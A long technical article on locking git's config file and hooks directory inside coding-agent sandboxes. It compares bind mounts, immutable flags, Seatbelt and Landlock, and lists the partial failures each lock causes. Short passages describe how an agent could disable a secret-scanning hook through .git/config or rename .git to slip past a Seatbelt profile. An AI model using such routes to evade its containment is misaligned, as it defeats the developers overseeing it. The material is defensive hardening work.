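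Locking .git/config would stop competing changes to `core.hooksPath` by keeping its current value. That value may be wrong, so it's worth running `git config get core.hooksPath` before applying the lock.

Trunk, a program that runs code checkers, once wrote more often than husky. In *hijacking hooks broke my git*, Ross reported that version 1.3.1 restored its hooks and took over `core.hooksPath` again whenever he ran `trunk check`. A command for checking code can therefore write to both `.git/config` and `.git/hooks`, although a later reply in the thread suggests that the problem has gone away.

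### lefthook

Lefthook is a hook manager that reads its checks from lefthook.yml. Like pre-commit, it writes a small script to the hooks directory for each event the project uses. It normally adds a prepare-commit-msg script even if the project doesn't need one, so that at least one lefthook script runs at every commit.

A developer can run `lefthook install` by hand, but in JavaScript projects this usually isn't necessary because lefthook's npm package has an install script that does it. npm runs that script only when it installs or updates the package, whereas husky's setup runs at every `npm install`. The script does nothing on build servers that set `CI`.

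Lefthook can also rewrite its hook scripts after installation. After an installation, it stores a checksum of the configuration in .git/info/lefthook.checksum. Each time git runs one of its hooks, lefthook compares the checksum with the current lefthook.yml and rewrites the scripts if the file has changed. Pulling a colleague's change to lefthook.yml can therefore cause a write to .git/hooks at the next commit. A project can turn this off with the `no_auto_install` setting.

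The result of a refused write depends on how lefthook started:

- `lefthook install` prints the system's error and exits with status 1.
- The npm install script ignores that status, so `npm install` succeeds. npm normally hides the output of such scripts unless they fail, and the developer may see no message at all.
- During a commit, lefthook warns that it had a problem synchronizing the hooks, then runs the checks anyway. The failed update leaves the old checksum in place, so the warning should return at each commit.

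A failed update usually does little damage. The existing scripts read lefthook.yml every time they run, so a new linter under an existing event takes effect without a write to the hooks directory. Only a check under a new event, such as the project's first pre-push check, won't run.

### Git LFS and Gerrit

Git LFS (Large File Storage) keeps large files such as images and videos on a separate server and puts small text pointers in the repository. It installs four hooks: pre-push, post-checkout, post-commit and post-merge. The pre-push hook uploads the large files before git sends the commits that refer to them. The other three make files read-only if the project requires people to reserve them before editing.

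The usual command is `git lfs install`. It writes the settings for Git LFS's filter, the program that swaps files and pointers, to the user's global configuration. If the developer runs it inside a repository, it installs the hooks there as well. With `--local`, the filter settings (`filter.lfs.clean`, `.smudge`, `.process` and `.required`) go into .git/config. Git LFS stores a few other values there by itself:

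- `lfs.repositoryformatversion`, the version of its own data format
- `lfs.URL.access`, the kind of login that a server needs
- `lfs.URL.locksverify`, which it sets to false if a server doesn't support reserving files

`git lfs track`, which adds a file pattern to the list of large files, also installs the Git LFS hooks. So does the filter that git starts whenever someone stages or checks out a large file. A plain `git add video.mp4` can therefore write to .git/hooks, and so can a clone before it finishes.

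In May 2024, Git 2.45.1 made a clone stop if it found an active hook that hadn't come from the templates. The commit message for the change to Git's *clone* command says that hooks running during a clone had made several earlier security flaws worse. But the change broke clones of projects that use Git LFS, which installs a post-checkout hook during the clone. Git 2.45.2 withdrew the change about two weeks later, along with a related restriction on `core.hooksPath`, as recorded in a commit to Git's *t1350 config hooks path*.

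When .git/hooks is locked, `git lfs install` prints the system's error and exits with a non-zero status. It then suggests `git lfs update --force`, which is meant for a conflict with an existing hook and won't help here. `git add` still works because the LFS filter ignores the failure. But if the pre-push hook was never there, `git push` sends the pointers without the files. Some servers reject such a push, but if the server accepts it, colleagues discover the files are missing when they try to download them.

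Gerrit, a code review server, needs one hook, commit-msg, which adds a Change-Id line to each commit message so that Gerrit can recognize revised versions of the same change. Developers download the hook from the server into .git/hooks with `scp` or `curl`, normally once per clone. If the directory is locked, the download fails with a write error and a non-zero exit status. Later commits then lack the line, and Gerrit rejects them at push if the project requires it.

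### Hooks defined in configuration

Git 2.54 and later also run hooks from configuration files. The release notes in Hamano (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.54.0*, mention defining them centrally as a possible use. Here is a hook that looks for passwords before both commits and pushes:

```
[hook "no-leaks"]
	event = pre-commit
	event = pre-push
	command = ~/bin/leak-detector
```

Git's manual page for `git hook` defines three keys, where NAME is any name the developer chooses:

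| Key | Meaning | If it occurs more than once |
|---|---|---|
| `hook.NAME.command` | the program or shell command to run | git uses the last value |
| `hook.NAME.event` | the event that triggers it | all values count, but an empty one clears those before it |
| `hook.NAME.enabled` | whether the hook is active (default `true`) | git uses the last value |

A developer adds such a hook by setting its command with `git config set` and adding each event with `git config set --append`. Both commands write to .git/config by default, or to ~/.gitconfig with `--global`. Locking only .git/hooks blocks neither command. Locking .git/config as well blocks the local write, but a developer outside the sandbox can still define the hook in ~/.gitconfig, and it then applies to the locked repository.

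A repository can also change hooks that the developer defined for all repositories, because .git/config overrides the global and system files. GitHub presents `hook.NAME.enabled = false` as a way to exempt one repository from a system-wide hook. An agent that can write .git/config can use the same line to switch off a password scanner, or set `hook.no-leaks.command` to another program. A team that moves its safety checks into global configuration therefore has more reason to lock .git/config.

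Configured hooks don't depend on `core.hooksPath`, so a configured scanner would keep running even while husky and Cursor each changed that setting. Git 2.54 runs configured hooks one at a time. Git 2.55, released in June 2026, adds an option to run them in parallel, according to its announcement. Git's documentation on the development branch lists a further key for this, `hook.NAME.parallel`. On that branch, a hook also can't be named after a known event, so `hook.pre-commit.command` causes a fatal error.

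### Tools, paths and triggers

In this table, "hooks directory" means .git/hooks unless `core.hooksPath` names another.

| Tool | Path it writes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| `git init`, `git clone` | .git/hooks, only files that are missing | creating a repository, or running `git init` again |
| `git submodule add`, `git submodule update --init` | the submodule's hooks directory, typically under .git/modules | cloning a missing submodule |
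| pre-commit | .git/hooks, one script per event | `pre-commit install`, usually once per clone |
| prek | hooks directory, one script per event | `prek install`, usually once per clone |
| husky 4 and earlier | .git/hooks | npm installing the husky package |
| husky 9 | `core.hooksPath` in .git/config, then .husky/_ | every `npm install` without a package name and every `npm ci`, through the "prepare" script |
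| Trunk 1.3.1 | its hooks and `core.hooksPath` | every `trunk check`, according to one user |
| lefthook | hooks directory and .git/info/lefthook.checksum | `lefthook install`, npm installing the package, or the first hook run after lefthook.yml changes |
| Git LFS | four scripts in the hooks directory | `git lfs install`, `git lfs track`, or staging or checking out a large file |
| Git LFS | `lfs.*` in .git/config, and `filter.lfs.*` with `--local` | first use in a repository, contact with a server, or `git lfs install --local` |
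| Gerrit's commit-msg hook | .git/hooks/commit-msg | a developer downloading it, usually once per clone |
| Hooks defined in configuration | `hook.NAME.*` in .git/config or the user's own file | `git config set` or editing the file by hand |

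## How does git update its configuration file, and how does each kind of lock stop it?

Git updates .git/config by writing a complete new version to a temporary file, .git/config.lock, and then renaming that file to .git/config, which replaces the old one. A lock can stop git from either creating the temporary file or renaming it, and the error message is different in each case. Making .git/config read-only with `chmod`, which is probably what most people would try first, prevents neither step.

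### One write, step by step

Suppose a developer runs `git config set user.email dev@example.com`. Git's source code takes these steps:

1. Git creates .git/config.lock with a pair of options, `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`, that make the call fail if the file already exists. If two git processes try at the same time, only one succeeds.
2. It opens .git/config for reading and parses the whole file. If it finds a syntax error, it stops.
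3. It gives the lock file the same permission bits as .git/config.
4. It copies the old text into the lock file up to the place of the change, writes the new line and copies the rest.
5. It closes the lock file and renames it to .git/config.

If a step after the first fails, git deletes the lock file, and .git/config stays as it was. Git also deletes the lock file if the developer interrupts it with Ctrl-C. A crash or a forced kill can leave the lock file behind.

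According to Git's older documentation of its lock-file interface, the procedure keeps other writers out and makes the update atomic, so a program that reads .git/config during the update gets either the complete old version or the complete new one.

Git reads the configuration file only after it has created the lock file, so two processes that change different settings can't lose each other's changes. If the first process still held the lock, the second used to fail immediately. A 2026 change to Git's source, described in Thalheim's *config: retry acquiring config.lock*, makes Git keep trying for one second by default, and a new setting, `core.configLockTimeout`, adjusts the limit. Any error other than an existing lock file still ends the attempt immediately, so a read-only mount doesn't add a delay to each command.

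Git goes through all five steps even if the setting already has the right value, for example when husky repeats its setup. Commands such as `git branch -m` and `git branch -d` use a separate function to rename or remove whole sections. That function uses the same lock file and final rename, and it rewrites the file even when it finds no matching section.

If .git/config is a symbolic link, Git's lock-file code follows the link and creates the lock file next to the real file. Whether the write succeeds then depends on the permissions of the real file's directory rather than those of .git.

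### Why chmod doesn't protect the file

The command `chmod 444 .git/config` removes everyone's write permission on the file, but this normally doesn't stop git from updating it. Git only reads the old file and then renames a new one over it, which doesn't require write permission on the old file. The rename does require write permission on the containing directory, according to Linux's manual page *rename(2)*. Developers normally have that permission on .git, since git couldn't stage or commit without it.

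In step 3, git copies the read-only permission bits to the new file, which it can still write to because it already has the file open. After the command, the output of `ls -l` is misleading because it still shows a read-only file, although the contents have changed.

Programs that write to the file in place do get an error. For example, `echo "# test" >> .git/config` prints "Permission denied" unless root runs it. An agent running as the file's owner can also restore the permission with another `chmod`.

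Removing write permission from the .git directory stops git at step 1. It also stops git from creating index.lock, which `git add` needs, so it in effect locks the whole directory. The owner can restore the permission at any time.

### Read-only mounts

On Linux, a read-only bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a path, often the one where it already is, and blocks writes through that path. Its effect on git's configuration updates depends on how much of .git the mount covers.

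If it covers all of .git, git can't create the lock file and stops at step 1:

```
error: could not lock config file .git/config: Read-only file system
```

If it covers only .git/config, the .git directory is still writable. Git creates config.lock there, fills it with the new text and fails at step 5:

```
error: could not write config file .git/config: Device or resource busy
```

Linux doesn't let a process replace a file or directory that is a mount point in that process's view of the file system. The `rename` manual page describes this restriction for directories, but it also applies to single files. In *When mounting `elasticsearch.yml`, docker displays `Device or resource busy`*, a user had mounted one settings file into a Docker container, and the search server Elasticsearch failed when it tried to rename a temporary file over that file. AH-Merii (2024), in *error: could not write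 config file /root/.gitconfig*, reported the same system error from git for the user's global configuration file inside a container.

Any mount over a single file blocks git's rename, even if the mount is writable. Making the mount read-only also blocks programs that write to the file in place, which get the error "Read-only file system". A read-only mount over .git/config therefore produces one error for `git config set` and another for an `echo` redirected to the file.

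"Device or resource busy" can also appear without such a mount. In *Ubuntu Docker Container Git Submodule*, Giulio got this error for .gitmodules after mounting a whole project folder into a container, but the same command sometimes worked. A mount over the file itself would have blocked every attempt. Nobody in the thread established the cause, but it may have been the layer Docker uses to share a folder from another operating system.

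### Trying it with bubblewrap

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program, started with `bwrap`, that runs a command in its own mount namespace. A mount namespace is a separate set of mounts that only the processes in it can see. The following command, run at the top of an ordinary repository with at least one commit, applies a two-path lock and tests it:

```
bwrap --dev-bind / / \
  --ro-bind "$PWD/.git/config" "$PWD/.git/config" \
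  --ro-bind "$PWD/.git/hooks" "$PWD/.git/hooks" \
  bash -c '
    git config set demo.key value   # Device or resource busy
    echo "# test" >> .git/config    # Read-only file system
    touch .git/hooks/pre-commit     # Read-only file system
    git tag lock-demo               # succeeds
  '
```

The first option makes the whole file system available as usual, and the next two put read-only mounts over the locked paths. Their order matters because bubblewrap applies later mounts on top of earlier ones. Creating the tag succeeds because git stores it under .git/refs, which is not locked. Versions of Git before 2.46 need `git config demo.key value`, without the word `set`.

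Bubblewrap doesn't need root if the system lets ordinary users create user namespaces, where a process can have some administrative rights that don't apply to the rest of the machine. Ubuntu has restricted this by default since version 24.04, so bubblewrap may need an extra security profile there. The command inside can't remove the mounts because bubblewrap starts it without the necessary rights. This example demonstrates the lock but isn't a complete sandbox, because a process inside could still use a program outside, such as the Docker daemon, to write the file.

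Both paths must exist before bubblewrap mounts them. A repository created with `--template=` has no hooks directory, so bubblewrap stops with an error. The `--ro-bind-try` option skips missing paths, which is worse here because the agent can then create .git/hooks. Running `mkdir -p .git/hooks` first avoids both problems.

### A write outside can remove the mount inside

Linux protects a mount point from replacement only in the namespace that contains the mount. In the developer's own terminal, .git/config is an ordinary file, so if the developer runs `git push -u` there while the agent is working, the command succeeds and replaces the file. Linux then removes the mount that covered the old file inside the sandbox, as the Linux manual page on mount namespaces describes. From then on, the agent can write to the new .git/config.

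You can reproduce this by starting `bash` in the sandbox instead of the four test commands, leaving it open, and running `git config set demo.key outside` in a second terminal. If you then set another value in the sandboxed shell, this second write succeeds, without any message that the lock is gone.

This happens only when the developer and the agent share one copy of the repository, as they usually do when the agent runs locally. Developers who use this lock should restart the sandbox after changing the configuration outside it. A mount over a directory avoids the problem because git replaces files inside .git, not the directory itself. With a whole-directory lock, the agent sees the developer's new configuration but still can't change it.

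### Immutable flags

An immutable flag is an attribute of the file itself. On Linux, root sets it with `chattr +i`. Nobody, including root, can then write to the file, rename it, delete it or put another file in its place until someone removes the flag.

Git can still create config.lock, because the flag on .git/config doesn't affect the rest of the directory. It fails at the rename:

```
error: could not write config file .git/config: Operation not permitted
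```

Programs that write in place get the same system error. These commands lock both paths, list the flags, try a write and unlock everything again:

```
sudo chattr +i .git/config
sudo chattr -R +i .git/hooks
lsattr -d .git/config .git/hooks
git config set demo.key value       # Operation not permitted
sudo chattr -R -i .git/config .git/hooks
```

Only a process with the Linux capability `CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE` can set or clear the flag. Root normally has this capability on the host, but root inside a Docker container doesn't by default. The flag therefore protects well against an agent in a container but poorly against one with passwordless `sudo` on the developer's machine.

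The flag only works on file systems that support it. Ext4, XFS and Btrfs do, but network folders mounted over NFS generally don't, and `chattr` prints an error there. The flag remains after a reboot, so it can interfere with unrelated work if a developer forgets about it. For example, `rm -rf project` deletes most of the project but fails on .git/config. Copies of the repository don't normally carry the flag.

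macOS has two similar flags. A file's owner can set the user flag with `chflags uchg .git/config` and clear it with `chflags nouchg`, without root. Git again reports "Operation not permitted" at the rename. An agent running as the developer can clear this flag unless a sandbox stops it, so on its own the flag is useful mainly against accidental changes. The system flag, `schg`, requires root.

### Locking the hooks directory

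Git and hook managers don't need the lock-file procedure to write hooks. Some create a new file and others overwrite an existing one, so a lock on the hooks directory has to stop both.

A read-only mount over .git/hooks covers everything below that path, so nobody inside the namespace can add, edit or delete a hook, or make one executable. They also can't move the directory away, because it is a mount point. If a hook is a symbolic link to a script elsewhere, for example in the working tree, the mount doesn't cover that script.

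An immutable flag on the directory alone protects much less. A directory is essentially a list of names, and the flag prevents changes to the list. Nobody can add, rename or remove a file, so an agent can't turn pre-commit.sample into an active hook by renaming it. But the contents of pre-commit belong to the file, and an agent can still overwrite them:

```
sudo chattr +i .git/hooks
touch .git/hooks/post-merge               # Operation not permitted
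echo "echo changed" >> .git/hooks/pre-commit   # succeeds if the hook exists
```

This gap matters in a project that uses pre-commit or lefthook, because the directory already contains active scripts. The `-R` option in the earlier example closes the gap by also setting the flag on each file.

### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has no bind mounts of the Linux kind. Its built-in sandbox, known as Seatbelt, checks each operation against a list of rules called a profile. The rules can name an exact path, with `literal`, or a directory and everything below it, with `subpath`. Apple has deprecated the command that runs a program under such a profile, `sandbox-exec`, but it still works:

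```
sandbox-exec -p '
  (version 1)
  (allow default)
  (deny file-write*
    (literal "/Users/dev/project/.git/config")
    (subpath "/Users/dev/project/.git/hooks"))
  (deny file-write-unlink
    (literal "/Users/dev/project/.git")
    (literal "/Users/dev/project"))
' git config set demo.key value
```

The profile allows everything except what its rules deny. No rule matches config.lock, so git can create that file, but renaming it to config fails with "Operation not permitted". A rule covering all of .git would stop git when it tries to create config.lock, with the same system error.

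The last rule prevents the agent from renaming .git or the project directory. Without it, an agent could rename .git, edit the configuration under a path that no rule covers, and rename the directory back. Mounts and immutable flags prevent this particular attack because they stay attached when the agent renames a directory above them. But an agent that can rename .git could still replace it with a copy that has a different configuration.

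Seatbelt rules also work for paths that don't exist yet, so a profile can protect a missing hooks directory. But the rules must use the real path. On macOS, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a rule that gives a repository's path as /tmp/... has no effect.

### Why Landlock needs help

Landlock is a security feature, in Linux since version 5.13, that lets a program limit its own file access, and that of any program it starts, without needing root. The program first lists the kinds of access to restrict, such as writing to files or creating them. It then adds rules that allow some of those kinds of access below certain directories. Landlock blocks any listed access that the rules don't allow.

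A rule for the project directory therefore also covers .git/config and .git/hooks, and no later rule of this kind can exclude them. A program can add a second set of restrictions on top of the first, but that set also consists of grants, so it could exclude the locked paths only by granting rights to everything else separately.

That doesn't work for git. If the second set grants write access to .git/objects, .git/refs and .git/logs, but not to .git itself, git can store a new object but can't create .git/index.lock, so `git add` fails. Granting the right to create files in .git would solve this, but would also cover .git/hooks below it. The same problem arises in the working tree, where an agent needs to create new files at the top level.

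The developers of OpenAI's Codex ran into this limit. The January 2026 change note for *codex-linux-sandbox*, its Linux sandbox program, states that Landlock alone can't prevent writes to .git when the top of the repository is writable. The change added read-only bind mounts, which the program sets up in several steps:

1. It moves into a new mount namespace, and a new user namespace if it needs one for the necessary rights.
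2. It makes the mounts private, so that its changes don't spread to the rest of the machine.
3. It mounts each protected path over itself.
4. It remounts those paths read-only. This takes a separate step because Linux's traditional mount call ignores the read-only option when it creates a bind mount.
5. It applies the Landlock rules.

Landlock has to be applied last because a process under its file rules can't change mounts. A write must then pass both checks, so the read-only mount blocks it even where Landlock would allow it.

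### Reading the error

This table shows the results for `git config set` when the setting is valid and no other git process is running. The lock applies to .git/config alone unless the first column names .git.

| Lock | Step that fails | Git's message begins | System error | Exit status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `chmod 444` | none | no message | none | 0 |
| `chmod 555` on .git | creating config.lock | could not lock config file | Permission denied | 255 |
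| read-only mount of .git | creating config.lock | could not lock config file | Read-only file system | 255 |
| read-only bind mount | rename | could not write config file | Device or resource busy | 4 |
| `chattr +i`, or `chflags uchg` on macOS | rename | could not write config file | Operation not permitted | 4 |
| Seatbelt rule | rename | could not write config file | Operation not permitted | 4 |
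| Landlock with no write access to .git | creating config.lock | could not lock config file | Permission denied | 255 |

Other commands often add a line such as `fatal: could not set 'remote.alice.url'` and exit with status 128.

The words after the last colon in git's "could not lock config file" message help identify the cause. The message can also appear in a repository that nobody has locked. Atlassian's *Git push fails with "error: could not lock config file"* attributes it to a leftover config.lock and advises users to delete that file. This is the right remedy if the message ends with "File exists" and no git process is still running. But the article's example ends with "No such file or directory", which normally means that the directory for the lock file is missing. Under a read-only mount, there is no leftover file to delete either.

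If only .git/config is locked, the agent can still leave a .git/config.lock file behind, either by creating it by hand or because the sandbox kills git in the middle of a write. The developer's next configuration change then fails with "File exists", even though .git/config isn't locked in the developer's terminal.

### Choosing between the mechanisms

The largest practical difference between the locks is which processes they affect. An immutable flag stops both the developer's and the agent's `git push -u` from recording an upstream branch. A private mount, a Seatbelt profile or a Landlock rule applies only to one process and the programs it starts.

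| Mechanism | Who can set it | Where it works | Who is affected | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only bind mount in a private namespace | any user, if the system allows user namespaces; otherwise root | any Linux file system | processes in that namespace | when the last process exits, or when someone outside replaces the mounted file |
| Read-only bind mount for the whole machine | root | any Linux file system | every user, including root | root unmounts it, or the machine restarts |
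| `chattr +i` | root | ext4, XFS, Btrfs and some others | every user, including root | root runs `chattr -i` |
| `chflags uchg` | the file's owner or root | macOS's own file systems | every user, including root | the owner or root runs `chflags nouchg` |
| Seatbelt profile | any user | macOS | the process and those it starts | when those processes exit |
| Landlock rules | any user | Linux 5.13 or later, if enabled | the process and those it starts | when those processes exit |

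For a single agent session on Linux, a private mount seems the best default. It needs no cleanup and doesn't affect the developer's terminal, but the developer must remember that a configuration write from that terminal can remove the lock on .git/config. An immutable flag avoids that weakness and suits a repository whose settings rarely change, such as one on a machine that only runs agents. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile serves the same purpose as the private mount.

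## Which commands fail under a lock, and what do they leave half done?

Locking only .git/hooks stops almost none of git's own commands. Locking both .git/config and .git/hooks still allows staging, committing and fetching, but it interrupts several other commands after they have already changed something. Locking the whole .git directory stops nearly every command that records work, but usually before the command changes anything, so it leaves less to repair.

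### Twenty-odd commands under three locks

The table uses four marks:

- **works**: the command does everything it normally does.
- **warning**: it does its job and prints an error about something that needs no repair.
- **clean**: it fails and changes nothing.
- **part-way**: it makes some of its changes and not others, whatever its exit status.

The numbers are exit statuses under the two-path lock, where 0 normally means success. The table assumes default settings, network access and branches that already exist unless the command creates them.

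| Command | Whole-directory lock | Two-path lock | Hooks-only lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status`, `git diff`, `git log` | works | works | works |
| `git add` | clean | works | works |
| `git commit` | clean | works | works |
| `git stash` | clean | works | works |
| `git fetch` | clean | works | works |
| `git rebase origin/main` | clean | works | works |
| `git switch main`, an existing local branch | clean | works | works |
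| `git switch -c fix origin/main` | clean | part-way (1) | works |
| `git switch parser-fix`, so far only on a remote | clean | part-way (1) | works |
| `git worktree add -b hotfix ../hotfix origin/main` | clean | part-way (255) | works |
| `git push` | warning | works | works |
| `git push -u origin fix` | part-way | part-way (0) | works |
| `git branch --set-upstream-to=origin/fix` | clean | clean (1) | works |
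| `git branch -m old new` | clean | part-way (128) | works |
| `git branch -d fix`, with a section in .git/config | clean | part-way (0) | works |
| `git branch -d fix`, without one | clean | warning (0) | works |
| `git remote add` | clean | clean (128) | works |
| `git remote rename` | clean | clean (1) | works |
| `git remote remove alice`, with no branch following it | clean | part-way (1) | works |
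| `git submodule update --init`, first time | clean | clean (128) | works |
| `git submodule deinit lib/lexer` | clean | part-way (0) | works |
| `npm install` with husky 9, first time | part-way | part-way (0) | works |
| `pre-commit install` | clean | clean (3) | clean |

### Why a read-only .git stops so much

Git stores new work in .git first. `git add` and `git commit` both need to create .git/index.lock, and they stop if they can't.

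`git stash` saves uncommitted changes as commits and then removes them from the working tree. Under a whole-directory lock, it fails before the removal, so the developer's edits stay in the working tree. `git fetch` fails even when the server has nothing new, because it still has to write FETCH_HEAD.

`git status` and `git diff` only need to read. They also try to save fresh file timestamps in the index to speed up the next run, but silently skip this if they can't create the lock file. An agent under a whole-directory lock can therefore inspect the repository normally, although `git status` may be slower in a large one.

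An ordinary `git push` also delivers its commits to the remote, because git only has to read them. Git then can't update its local record of the remote branch, so it prints an error and `git status` still reports the commits as unpushed. An agent that pushes again sees "Everything up-to-date".

OpenAI accepted these drawbacks when it made .git read-only in the macOS sandbox of its coding agent, Codex. The documentation in that change, *feat*, warns that commands like `git commit` will fail by default and that Codex will have to ask permission.

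### A push without its upstream branch

Git's source code carries out `git push -u origin fix` in this order:

1. It runs the pre-push hook.
2. It sends the commits and asks the server to update its branch.
3. It prints the result.
4. It tries to record the upstream branch in .git/config.
5. It updates origin/fix, the local record of the remote branch.

A two-path lock blocks only step 4. The output then looks roughly like this:

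```
To https://example.com/team/project.git
 * [new branch]      fix -> fix
error: could not write config file .git/config: Device or resource busy
error: unable to write upstream branch configuration
hint:
hint: After fixing the error cause you may try to fix up
hint: the remote tracking information by invoking:
hint:   git branch --set-upstream-to=origin/refs/heads/fix
```

The exit status is 0 because git ignores the result of step 4 when determining whether the push succeeded. The commits are on the server, and only the link between the local and remote branches is missing.

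In at least some versions of git, the last line of the hint contains the branch's full name, refs/heads/fix, and git rejects the command as printed. The correct form is `git branch --set-upstream-to=origin/fix`, which also won't work until someone unlocks the file.

Older versions of git could report a failed step as successful. In the 2015 mailing-list thread *race condition when pushing*, a user ran the same push three times. The third time, git printed "could not commit config file .git/config" and then reported that it had set the branch up to track its remote counterpart. In *branch*, Steinhardt fixed the false report after running into it with a leftover config.lock.

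The fix deliberately lets the push continue. Steinhardt's commit message explains that aborting is reasonable when someone sets an upstream branch explicitly, but `git push` and `git clone` would lose information if they aborted at that point. Printing an error and then exiting successfully is a sensible compromise for a developer reading the screen, but a script that checks only the exit status won't detect the problem.

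### A switch that changes the files but not the branch

`git switch -c fix origin/main` leaves the most dangerous state in the table. Git's source from 2024 performs the switch as follows:

1. It changes the index and the working tree to match origin/main.
2. It creates the branch fix.
3. It tries to record the upstream branch, and exits with status 1 if that fails.
4. It points HEAD at fix.
5. It runs the post-checkout hook.

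Under a two-path lock, git never reaches step 4. The new branch exists and the working tree contains its files, but the developer is still on the old branch. The same happens with `git checkout -b`, and with `git switch parser-fix` when git has to create the local branch from a remote one.

Suppose main is three commits behind origin/main when the agent runs the command. `git status` then shows "On branch main" and lists the changes from those three commits as staged. If the agent edits a file and commits, the commit goes on main and contains the colleagues' changes as well as its own. If the agent then runs `git push -u origin fix`, git pushes the branch without the agent's commit.

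When main and origin/main are identical, `git status` shows nothing unusual, but the next commit still goes on main. The branch name that `git commit` prints in brackets is the clearest sign of this. `git branch --show-current` shows the branch before a commit, so it's a sensible check after any failed switch. Parts of this code have changed since 2024, and the current Git manual describes a new way for `git switch -m` to carry local edits to another branch.

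If nobody has committed yet, `git switch fix` completes the switch. The branch now exists locally, so the command doesn't need to write to .git/config. According to Debian's copy of Git's manual page, *git-switch.adoc*, git aborts a switch only if it would lose local changes, and here the files already match the target. The switch may still fail if the agent has staged edits in the meantime. In that case, `git symbolic-ref HEAD refs/heads/fix` performs only the missing step 4 and leaves the files and index alone. This command is safe here only because step 1 has already finished.

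If the agent has made one commit on main by mistake, these commands move its content to fix and restore main:

```
git switch fix
git restore --source=main --staged --worktree :/
git commit -m "Fix parser"
git branch -f main main~1
git push origin fix
```

The second command copies every tracked file from the mistaken commit. Since `fix` already contains the three earlier commits, the new commit on it records only the agent's change. None of the five commands writes to `.git/config` under default settings.

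A whole-directory lock can't cause this problem, because git needs index.lock for step 1 and stops before it changes a file.

`git worktree add -b hotfix ../hotfix origin/main` fails more mildly. It creates the branch `hotfix`, fails to record the upstream branch and exits without creating the new directory. The developer's existing files and `HEAD` don't change. Running `git worktree add ../hotfix hotfix` afterwards creates the worktree from the existing branch.

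### Renamed and deleted branches

`git branch -m old new` renames the ref, updates HEAD if the branch is checked out, and then renames the branch's section in .git/config. Under a two-path lock, the last step fails and git exits with status 128 and the message "branch is renamed, but update of config-file failed". The branch works under its new name but has lost its upstream branch and any other settings.

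The section for `old` is still in `.git/config`. If someone later creates a branch called `old`, that branch picks up the leftover settings, including an upstream branch its creator never chose.

Earlier versions of git could leave the repository in a worse state. *rename_ref(): only print a warning when config-file update fails* (Hjemli, 2007) described a failure that left HEAD pointing to a branch that no longer existed. *Fix renaming branch without config file* (Bosch) fixed a rename that aborted in an "inconsistent state" when the repository had no configuration file. Neither change helps when the file exists but is locked.

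`git branch -d` only warns about the same failure and exits with status 0. It deletes the ref and prints "Deleted branch fix", but fails to remove the section and warns "update of config-file failed". The leftover section can affect a later branch of the same name, just as after a rename.

The warning is harmless if the branch never had settings, because git tries to rewrite the file even when there is no section to remove. `git config --get-regexp '^branch\.fix\.'` shows whether any settings remain for the branch `fix`.

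Commands that only change the upstream branch fail cleanly. `git branch --unset-upstream` used to be an exception because it could exit successfully without removing anything. *branch* (Steinhardt, 2016) made it stop with an error.

### Remotes and submodules

`git remote add` starts by writing the remote's address to .git/config, so a lock stops it before it changes anything. With `-f`, it also never fetches. `git remote rename` makes many changes, but it updates the remote's section in .git/config first and stops if that fails. The remote-tracking branches therefore keep their old names, and nothing needs repair.

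When `.git/config` is locked, how far `git remote remove` gets depends on whether a local branch tracks the remote. If one does, git fails at its first step, clearing that branch's settings. If none does, git deletes the remote-tracking branches and then fails to delete the remote's section of the config. `git fetch <remote>` restores the deleted remote-tracking branches if the server still has those branches.

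`git submodule init` tries to write `submodule.NAME.active` to `.git/config` and continues if that fails. It then tries to write the submodule's URL, and if that fails, it exits with status 128 and the message "Failed to register url for submodule path". `git submodule update --init` runs the same code before it clones anything, so under a lock it leaves the submodule's directory empty. If a developer initialized the submodules before locking the file, `git submodule update --init` works normally because it has nothing to add to the file.

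An agent may next try plain `git submodule update`, which skips uninitialized submodules and exits with status 0. If the build then can't find a source file, the agent may look for the fault in the project's code.

`git submodule deinit` deletes the submodule's files before it removes the section from .git/config. Under a two-path lock, the files are deleted but the section stays, yet git prints that it has unregistered the submodule and exits with status 0. Under a whole-directory lock, the check for local modifications fails because it uses a command that needs index.lock. Git then wrongly reports that the submodule contains local modifications and suggests `-f`, which deletes the files.

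### What an agent may wrongly conclude

Coding agents usually see a command's output and exit status, but they often join commands with `&&`, which uses only the exit status to decide whether to run the next one. When `.git/config` and `.git/hooks` are locked, that status can wrongly indicate either success or failure.

Under a lock, `git push -u` can exit with status 0 without setting the upstream branch. If the agent then runs `git pull`, it fails because the branch has no upstream, and the agent may conclude that the push didn't work. `npm install` can also exit with status 0 when husky's checks are missing, which suggests that they are active.

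Under a lock, `git switch -c` can create the branch and still exit with status 1, which suggests that nothing happened. An agent that tries again gets the error "a branch named 'fix' already exists" and may choose another name, which fails in the same way and adds another stray branch. After a failed rename, retrying gives an error that no branch called `old` exists, so the agent may think it has lost the branch.

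The system's error text can be misleading too. "Device or resource busy" sounds temporary, but a mount causes this error at every attempt until someone removes the mount. An IBM support page shows "unable to write upstream branch configuration" in a case involving a leftover lock file, and recommends deleting config.lock. An agent that follows this advice when a mount is the cause may delete a lock file that another git process is using, and it still won't be able to write .git/config.

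Even a clean failure can stop a larger job. In Armbian's *Git workaround failure*, a script that builds Linux images stopped with error 255 because git couldn't write the user's global configuration on a read-only file system. The script was only trying to mark a directory as safe before starting the build. Project setup scripts that call `git config` can stop the same way when .git/config is locked.

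### Repairs

Most of these states are easy to repair once someone recognizes them. The commands in the middle column of this table work while .git/config is locked, but those in the last column need it unlocked.

| State | Repair under the two-path lock | Remaining step outside the lock |
|---|---|---|
| pushed branch fix has no upstream branch | not needed for more pushes with `git push origin fix` | `git branch --set-upstream-to=origin/fix fix` |
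| files switched to fix, HEAD still on main | `git switch fix` | set an upstream branch if one is wanted |
| branch hotfix exists without its worktree | `git worktree add ../hotfix hotfix` | set an upstream branch if one is wanted |
| branch renamed, settings still under the old name | `git branch -m new old`, to undo the rename | or `git config --rename-section branch.old branch.new`, to complete it |
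| branch fix deleted, section left behind | none | `git config --remove-section branch.fix` |
| remote alice present, its remote-tracking branches gone | `git fetch alice`, to restore them | or `git remote remove alice`, to finish removing it |
| submodule files deleted, section left behind | `git submodule update lib/lexer`, to restore them | or `git config --remove-section submodule.lib/lexer`, to finish removing it |
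| packages installed without husky's hooks | none | `npm run prepare` |

Renaming the branch back under the lock also prints an error and exits with status 128, because git tries to update the configuration again. The branch still gets its old name back, and its settings match that name again.

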